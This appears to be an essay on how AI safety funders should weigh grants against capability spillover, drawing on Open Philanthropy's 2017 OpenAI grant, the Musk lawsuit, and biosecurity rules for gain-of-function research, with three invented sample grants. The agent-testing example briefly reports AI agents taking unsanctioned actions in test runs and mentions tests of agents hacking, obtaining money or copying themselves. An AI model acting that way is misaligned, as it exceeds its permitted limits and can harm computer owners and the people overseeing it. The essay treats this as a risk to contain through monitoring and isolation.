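Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT, offered none of these. Christiano would have had no occasion in 2017 to send a 24-hour notice. The method passed through several teams before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more than two years after a three-year grant awarded in 2017 would have ended. At each yearly review, reviewers would have found the researchers doing what they had promised.

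Acceleration is harder still to catch, because nobody will ever observe the date on which powerful AI would otherwise have arrived.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The most debated AI safety grant is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives the terms and reasons. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join its board. He and another board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

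Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research it funded. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations at the front of AI research, partly to increase safety work there and partly to make that work respectable elsewhere. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

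In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, but didn't discuss whether the grant might speed that up. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal. One follow-up question was whether OpenAI still led in talent and in how likely it was to make progress towards transformative AI, so faster progress would have counted in the partnership's favour. The question for renewal was whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. That question was broad enough to include acceleration, but Open Philanthropy didn't name any finding that would stop the payments.

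Open Philanthropy did disclose its personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. People that close to a grantee will find it hard to conclude in an informal review that the grant has gone wrong.

Criticism began almost immediately. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement of itself as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later critics added that the endorsement drew talented people to OpenAI and that the board seat achieved little. In November 2023 the board, which by then included a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

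Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal. But he thought that OpenAI had set good precedents too, and that the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He disputed that the grant had done more harm than good, but added that he didn't know.

The disagreement persists because the grant could have had an effect in at least three ways, and nobody can measure any of them.

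One critic's figures put OpenAI's 2017 spending at about $32 million, so a year's instalment of the grant would have covered nearly a third of it. That looks like a large contribution to AI progress, but a defender who had reviewed correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky thought that, without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next money sooner and set up its for-profit company earlier. In that case, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down. The critics answered that AI research depends partly on luck, and more money pays for more attempts at a breakthrough.

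The endorsement may have mattered more. Another defender guessed that people with similar concerns about AI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, though most of them were not there because of the grant. If the grant was responsible for even 1% of that effect, it brought powerful AI forward by about 2 to 11 days. That is large compared with the earlier estimates, but it comes from multiplying two guesses.

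Influence on the board could outweigh both. The same defender thought that making OpenAI 5% more focused on safety would easily justify making the race 0.001% faster, which is about 53 minutes over ten years. A sceptic thought a speed-up of 0.1%, or nearly four days, might be enough to reverse that judgement. Nobody could tell from any record which figure is closer, and much of what happened on the board is confidential. Even the dismissal of Altman is ambiguous evidence. If he had not returned, some critics would probably regard the grant as a success, although the decision to fund it in 2017 would have been the same.

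### Slow harm in biology

The contrast with biology is smaller than the 24-hour notice suggests. The spread of Covid-19 from Wuhan in late 2019 was obvious, but people still disagree about whether the virus reached humans from an animal or a laboratory, and investigators have not agreed on who, if anyone, was responsible. If a laboratory was, a five-year funding ban would be trivial compared with the harm.

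Governments tightened their rules on risky virology without waiting to learn whether a virus had escaped from a laboratory. In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) recalls that fears of a laboratory escape greatly increased concern about such research before the new American policies of 2024 and 2026. An AI funder can likewise act on a plausible harm that it can't prove.

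A laboratory notebook, an early patient's sample or a closely related virus in a wild animal could still settle where Covid-19 came from, but no missing document can settle the question about OpenAI, which is what would have happened without the grant.

Published biology can also cause harm long after publication. Scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and its genetic sequence is public. If someone used it as a weapon in 2035, the original grant would have ended decades earlier, and a stop-work order could not recall the sequence. Biology funders therefore rely on decisions made before publication to limit this kind of harm, as AI funders must. But after such an attack, investigators could compare the virus with the published one, whereas a company that adopts a training method may leave no trace of where it learned it.

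Benefits are also hard to attribute. Wain-Hobson challenges defenders of dangerous gain-of-function research to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that it helped to produce. Supporters of a safety grant could struggle to meet a similar demand, since there may be many explanations for why a catastrophe didn't happen. It would be unfair to require proof that a grant sped up AI development while accepting a plausible story about its benefit.

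### Terms for an AI safety grant

Staged payments are the easiest condition to add. The funder pays for a year at a time and releases the next instalment after checking the grantee's output, spending and plans. The funder would then detect a project that has drifted from testing models into making them stronger, but would miss any harm that comes after the last payment, which is when most of RLHF's spillover came.

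A grantee can game the checks by promising easy milestones or by leaving the commercially useful part of the work until the last instalment has arrived. The funder can also undermine the checks by paying automatically because refusing would be embarrassing. Before the first payment, the funder should therefore write down what finding would stop the second. Yearly payments also make it harder for a small group to hire people, so funders should use them only where the review found a specific risk.

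A condition on changes of direction can cover more. The US rule that researchers report new aims, personnel or institutions is a good starting point. A funder could require an AI grantee to give 30 days' notice before forming a company, taking investment, licensing its results or starting to train much larger models, and could suspend the remaining money while it reviews the change. According to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A notice clause would have covered that change, but on a yearly payment schedule only about a third of Open Philanthropy's money could still have been unpaid by then.

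A donor who relies on the courts instead of setting conditions may sue too late. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI roughly $38 million according to Mint's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI case*, sued in 2024 over its change from a non-profit to a for-profit business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had missed the deadlines of three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports. Musk said he fully understood the change only in 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. The judge dismissed his claims without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and Musk announced an appeal. A requirement to notify donors in writing would at least have established when he knew.

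This condition would miss staff who leave to start a company, as Epoch's did, because the grantee itself hasn't changed. A grantee can avoid it by having a separate organisation do the commercial work, or by describing its aims so loosely that nothing counts as a change. General support, which OpenAI received, makes loose descriptions especially easy. But a funder shouldn't respond by prescribing every experiment. Berger and Oehlsen explain that Open Philanthropy gave its early grantees substantial flexibility because nobody knew which approaches would work. A condition that lists only a few commercial steps leaves that freedom mostly intact.

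A requirement to report unexpected capability gains is the closest equivalent to the American duty to halt. The grant agreement has to define what counts, for example a method that raises a model's score on a named general benchmark by more than five percentage points, or that halves the computing power needed for the same score. The grantee would tell the funder within two weeks and withhold the method until the two had revisited the publication plan. The research could continue, because a training method on the grantee's own computers, unlike an escaped pathogen, does no immediate harm.

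Such a clause would detect a sudden, measurable improvement. It would miss gains that appear only in models far larger than the grantee can afford, and gains whose importance nobody recognises, as happened with RLHF. A grantee could also evade it, most obviously by never running the benchmark. To prevent this, the funder can require the test at fixed intervals and pay someone else to repeat it for a random sample of grantees who reported nothing. If it audits 25% of them every year, a grantee who hides a gain throughout a three-year project has a 58% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75³). A small funder with 40 such grants would pay for ten audits a year.

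A foundation's ban on a researcher has less force than the government's. An American virologist barred from federal money loses the main source of funding, while an AI researcher barred by one foundation can apply to another. A ban matters more if the largest funder imposes it, or if funders tell one another why they barred someone.

After the grant ends, the funder can still track who cites, uses or hires from the project.

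| Later check | What it would detect | What it would miss | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | AI companies building on the method in their published papers | Unpublished work, and whether a citation reflects real use | A company can leave out the citation |
| Use of code, data or models | Companies copying or adapting what the project released | Private copies and methods that a company rebuilt from the description | The grantee can release the material through someone else's account |
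| Hiring | Staff and trainees moving to teams that build or sell AI | People who don't reply, and what someone with a vague job title really does | People can delay a move until after the count or call the new job "safety" |

These checks need a comparison group. Suppose 12 of a programme's 40 trainees join teams that build AI products, and 10 of 40 similar applicants it rejected do the same. The programme may then account for only two of the moves, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The comparison is rough, because the programme presumably chose the stronger applicants.

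The funder should choose the checks before making the award and repeat them after one, three and five years, because RLHF took about five years to reach ChatGPT. For the OpenAI grant, the checks would have shown the organisation growing more influential and more commercial, but not how much of this Open Philanthropy caused. The checks are more useful across many grants. If a funder tracked 300 projects and found that AI companies had adopted the methods of six, it could start its next estimate of spillover at 2% instead of guessing, as it does now.

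## Weighing approval against refusal, with three sample grants

Once a funder has estimated the harm and drafted the conditions, the decision to pay often depends on who has the burden of proof. Under NTI's guidance, it falls on the people who want the project. If they can't meet the guidance's four core requirements, which include safety and the lack of a safer alternative, the research should not go ahead.

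### Why biology puts the burden on the researcher

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) takes this rule from the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics that followed the Nazi medical experiments. Under the code, an experiment that endangers human life is acceptable only if its humanitarian benefits offset the risk and could not be obtained more safely. The code was meant to protect participants, who can at least refuse, but an escaped virus could infect people who never agreed to take part.

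The burden also makes sense because the experiment itself may create the danger. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports about 1,000 human H5N1 cases in two decades. A strain that spreads easily between people might never exist unless a laboratory made it. A funder who wrongly refuses the experiment loses the world some knowledge, but one who wrongly approves it could cause millions of deaths.

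Refusing an AI safety grant doesn't remove the danger the way refusing a grant to create a pathogen can. AI companies will keep building more capable models whatever a foundation decides, and without the grant fewer people will study how those models fail. In an online debate about training models to misbehave, one participant argued that creating new pathogens is a bad idea because they probably wouldn't appear otherwise. But if giant companies were already designing deadly pathogens and putting them in the water supply, it would make sense to create some in a desperate search for countermeasures.

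On this view, the companies should have to prove that their plans are safe. *Introducing Superalignment* set out OpenAI's 2023 plan to solve the core problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years. In the discussion of it, one commenter asked whether AI companies shouldn't need much stronger theoretical foundations before attempting this. The commenter thought that in practice sceptics have to produce the convincing argument, because they have little other power to stop a company. A grantmaker can't change that, but one who applied NTI's standard to every safety project would demand proof from small groups that study the danger, while the companies creating it carried on as before.

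### Dangers that exist anyway

Defenders of gain-of-function research made a similar argument about nature. Kawaoka wrote in 2012 that bird flu viruses in the wild might already be a threat, because flu viruses mutate constantly. According to *Nature*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison news release about his article, some of the mutations his and Fouchier's teams identified had already appeared in viruses circulating in certain countries. His mutant virus hadn't killed any ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. He thought it would be "irresponsible not to study" how such mutations work, since they might emerge in nature, as quoted in Truthdig's *Scientist*.

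*A Plea for Caution*, a reply from the same year, argues that keeping the ferret-adapted virus would bring a limited benefit if an unlikely event happened, but enormous harm if the virus escaped from a laboratory, which was more likely. Five years later, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argued that the expected benefits had yet to appear and the risks remained. Kawaoka may have been right about nature, but that didn't show that his experiment made anyone safer.

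The argument that others will do it anyway can also excuse almost anything, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted about publishing. Even if a danger is certain to arrive, a grant can make it arrive sooner, which is the relevant harm for most AI safety grants.

The AI version of the argument is still better than Kawaoka's because it is easier to check. Anyone can see which models companies have released and test what they do, whereas nobody knew whether bird flu would ever acquire the right mutations by itself. A funder can therefore ask of each project whether the danger it studies already exists in a model that people use or that a developer is known to be building. The danger already exists when a grantee tests a released model for hacking ability. But if a grantee trains an openly available model to hack better than any existing one, the danger comes from the grant, and the applicant should have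 to meet the full biosecurity standard.

### What refusal costs in biology

Biologists also complain that refusal does harm. ASM (2026), the professional body formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, said in July that the new US policy would hinder the country's response to future outbreaks. It objected to the policy's broad definitions, heavy penalties and unclear line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research, and said that some work that complied with the existing rules now seemed to count as dangerous. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

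Infection Control Today reported that infection-control specialists have raised similar objections. When Congress considered a funding ban in 2024, ASM and other scientific societies warned that the ban would leave American service members at risk of biological attack.

ASM represents researchers who could lose money under the policy, and in its July statement it didn't name a vaccine or treatment that the policy would have prevented. The earlier American system provides little help in measuring how much useful research a policy like this blocks, because reviewers apparently never refused a proposal outright under the 2017 framework. The New Atlantis describes two projects that resumed after the funding pause and a third that reviewers approved with changes, and whose funding then went to alternative approaches.

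Still, the U.S. government has accepted that delay can be harmful, since it allows faster reviews in emergencies. Faster reviews help once an outbreak has begun, but researchers can't recover the years they might have spent preparing for it.

Refusing grants therefore loses some benefit in both fields. The loss is probably larger in AI if a funder refuses every project with some capabilities spillover, since that would rule out much of the field. Refusing a single project loses much less, because the money can go to another project, and the loss is only the difference between their benefits.

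### Assumptions for three invented grants

The three grants below are invented, and so are most of the numbers. When Lipsitch presented his risk calculations at a workshop in 2015, Fouchier told him, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense," according to The New Atlantis. But a funder who avoids numbers still makes the same guesses, and nobody can check them because they are unstated. The numbers here are mainly useful for showing which guess the decision depends on.

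Benefits and harms are both measured in researcher-years. One researcher-year is the work an average AI safety researcher does in a year. As before, acceleration counts as working time lost to the whole field.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People working full-time on AI safety | 1,000 | Same as in the earlier acceleration estimate |
| Acceleration from one ChatGPT-sized effect | 16 weeks (2,688 hours) | The highest estimate by Christiano's critic |
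| Work lost to one such effect | 307 researcher-years | 1,000 × 2,688 ÷ 8,760 |
| Cost of one researcher-year | $150,000 | Invented |
| Next-best use of the money | Three-quarters as much research, with no risk | Invented |

The 16 weeks is deliberately pessimistic. Christiano's highest estimate was four weeks, which would reduce the loss to 77 researcher-years.

### $300,000 for open interpretability research

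Two researchers want to spend a year tracing how an openly available language model reaches its answers. They will publish their papers and code.

If the biosecurity steps are applied unchanged, the project leaves the review at NTI's first question, because all the work takes place on computers, and the US policy doesn't cover it either. If a reviewer skipped the screening and went straight to the four core requirements, the project would fail, because the researchers can't promise a near-term public health benefit. The result would depend entirely on where the reviewer started, not on the project's risks.

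Some scientists object to judging research by its practical benefits, even in virology. The New Atlantis cites a 2014 paper in which Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale argued that reviewers should count what an experiment teaches about nature, even if that is almost impossible to quantify. An interpretability funder has to accept some version of this argument, because the project will produce only knowledge.

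With the AI questions, three of the four answers are no. The project involves nothing biological, the model can't act outside the experiment, and the results would be hard to misuse. But an AI company might want them even if it had no interest in safety, so the funder has to estimate the spillover. Suppose the project has a 0.1% chance of an effect as large as ChatGPT's:

- research produced: $300,000 ÷ $150,000 = 2 researcher-years
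- expected loss from acceleration: 0.1% × 307 = 0.3
- net benefit: 1.7
- next-best use of the money: 1.5

The funder should approve the grant and let the researchers publish openly. The one special condition is that they pause and notify the funder if they discover how to make models more capable. This condition is needed even though the research has a harmless aim, because such research can still produce dangerous results. In the early 2000s, for example, two Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a more lethal strain of mousepox.

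The decision reverses if the chance of a ChatGPT-sized effect is above 0.16%, or about one in 600. With Christiano's figure of four weeks, it reverses at 0.65%, or about one in 150. No reviewer can reliably tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 600, but confusing them would do little harm, since the two uses of the money differ by only 0.2 researcher-years. A reviewer is more likely to recognise an unusual project, such as a method that could change how developers train every language model. If that project had a 1% chance of a ChatGPT-sized effect, the expected loss would be 3.1 researcher-years, more than the grant would produce. The funder should then refuse it, unless restricting publication would greatly reduce that chance.

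The funder also has to consider whether someone else would do the work. If half of both the benefit and the spillover would happen without the grant, the net benefit falls to about 0.85 researcher-years, and the funder should choose the other project unless it is equally likely to happen anyway. Even when a project is harmless, the chance that others will do it is a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

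### $1 million to test what AI agents can do

A non-profit wants to give the strongest available models a web browser and a command line, then test whether they can break into computers, obtain money or copy themselves to other machines. It plans 2,000 runs.

This project falls outside biosecurity review at the same question as the interpretability grant, even if some of its tests include questions about pathogens. That is a greater loss here because the later steps would fit the project well. NTI's questions about safety staff, past record and pause plans are sensible to ask a team that runs AI agents, and the American duty to halt and report would also be suitable.

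Using the AI questions, the funder finds two risks. Agents could act on real computers, as they did in the testing accidents of 2026, and AI companies could use the test tasks to train better agents. AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, about 164 of the grantee's 2,000 runs would include such actions if it left the internet open.

In a closed environment, an agent can reach outsiders only if the isolation fails. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this leading to a serious accident that would do $1 million of damage, equal to 6.7 researcher-years. Suppose also that the grantee keeps the tasks private, which limits the chance of a ChatGPT-sized effect to 0.1%.

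| Researcher-years | Closed environment | Open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Research produced | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Expected accident damage | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Expected loss from acceleration | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Net benefit | 6.2 | −0.3 |
| Next-best use of the money | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The open-internet column assumes one serious accident, which is pessimistic because AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its ten runs. But the funder would still do better funding the next-best project unless the expected damage was below about $200,000.

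The funder should approve the project only if it runs under live monitoring in a closed environment that someone outside the team has checked, and only if the team gets new approval before switching to a stronger model. The outside check would cost $50,000, a third of a researcher-year, which is much less than an accident would cost. The funder should also set aside money or buy insurance to compensate victims, because the calculation counts their losses as if the AI safety field bore them. A company whose computers an agent damages gets nothing from the research and never agreed to the risk.

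The decision reverses if the chance of a serious accident is more than about 20%, or if an accident would do over about $10 million of damage. The chance could plausibly be that high with a team that has no security experience, and the damage could be that great in tests on agents that can spread by themselves. If the team insists on open internet access, the funder should refuse and tell other funders why, since the project needs only one optimistic funder to go ahead.

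### $2 million for a training programme

A training programme wants to teach 40 people to do AI safety research. In an earlier group of the same size, 24 joined AI companies, 12 of them on safety teams and 12 on teams that build or sell more capable models.

This application does not reach the first question of a biosecurity review, because it has no experiment to screen. Some biology rules come close to covering it. The U.S. government counts funding for research capacity, such as the construction of high-containment laboratories, as life sciences research. NTI recommends references and background checks for laboratory staff. But those checks assess whether someone can be trusted with a pathogen, and neither document covers where a scientist will work after the training.

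For an AI funder, the graduates are the part of the project that a company would want. The funder again compares 40 trainees with 40 rejected applicants, this time counting safety jobs as well. These numbers are invented:

| Later work | Trainees | Rejected applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, at companies or elsewhere | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| Building or selling more capable AI | 12 | 10 | +2 |
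| Something else | 8 | 18 | −10 |

If each difference lasts three years, the programme adds 24 researcher-years of safety work and six of capabilities work. Suppose 20,000 people work on capabilities worldwide and progress is proportional to their number. The six extra researcher-years would then bring advanced AI forward by about 2.6 hours, and the safety field would lose 0.3 researcher-years. This probably overstates the harm, because progress also depends on computing power.

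The greater worry is a rare large effect, such as a graduate founding a company that speeds up the whole industry. If the programme has a 1% chance of causing an effect as large as ChatGPT's, that adds 3.1 researcher-years to the expected loss. The net benefit is then 20.6 researcher-years, compared with 10 for the next-best use of the money.

The 24 researcher-years that make the programme look like an easy choice overstate its benefit. Somebody has to pay the researchers' salaries, which come to $3.6 million by the assumption above, and whoever does so deserves part of the credit for their work. If they deserve half, the net benefit falls to 8.6 researcher-years and the funder should refuse. This adjustment matters most when the salaries come from other safety donors, who could have hired someone else. If an AI company pays a graduate to work on safety with money it would otherwise have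 spent on its products, no safety donor loses anything. Such jobs are some of the programme's best results, so a funder who counted every job at an AI company as a harm would undervalue the programme.

Even with full credit, the decision reverses if the programme adds fewer than five safety researchers instead of eight. The funder can't rule that out from one group of trainees, because a difference of eight could arise by chance if the true figure were anywhere from about zero to 16. Data from three groups of the same size would narrow the range to about three to 13. The number of graduates on capabilities teams matters little by comparison, since adding 12 instead of two would raise the expected loss by only 1.5 researcher-years. The chance of a rare large effect would have to exceed about 4.5% to reverse the decision.

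The funder should approve one group of trainees, without promising to renew, and ask for results from all the earlier groups before paying. The organisers should follow both trainees and rejected applicants for at least three years, and record what each person does and who funds it. If the programme still seems to add fewer than five safety researchers per 40 trainees, the funder should stop funding it, even if none of its graduates has gone to work on capabilities.
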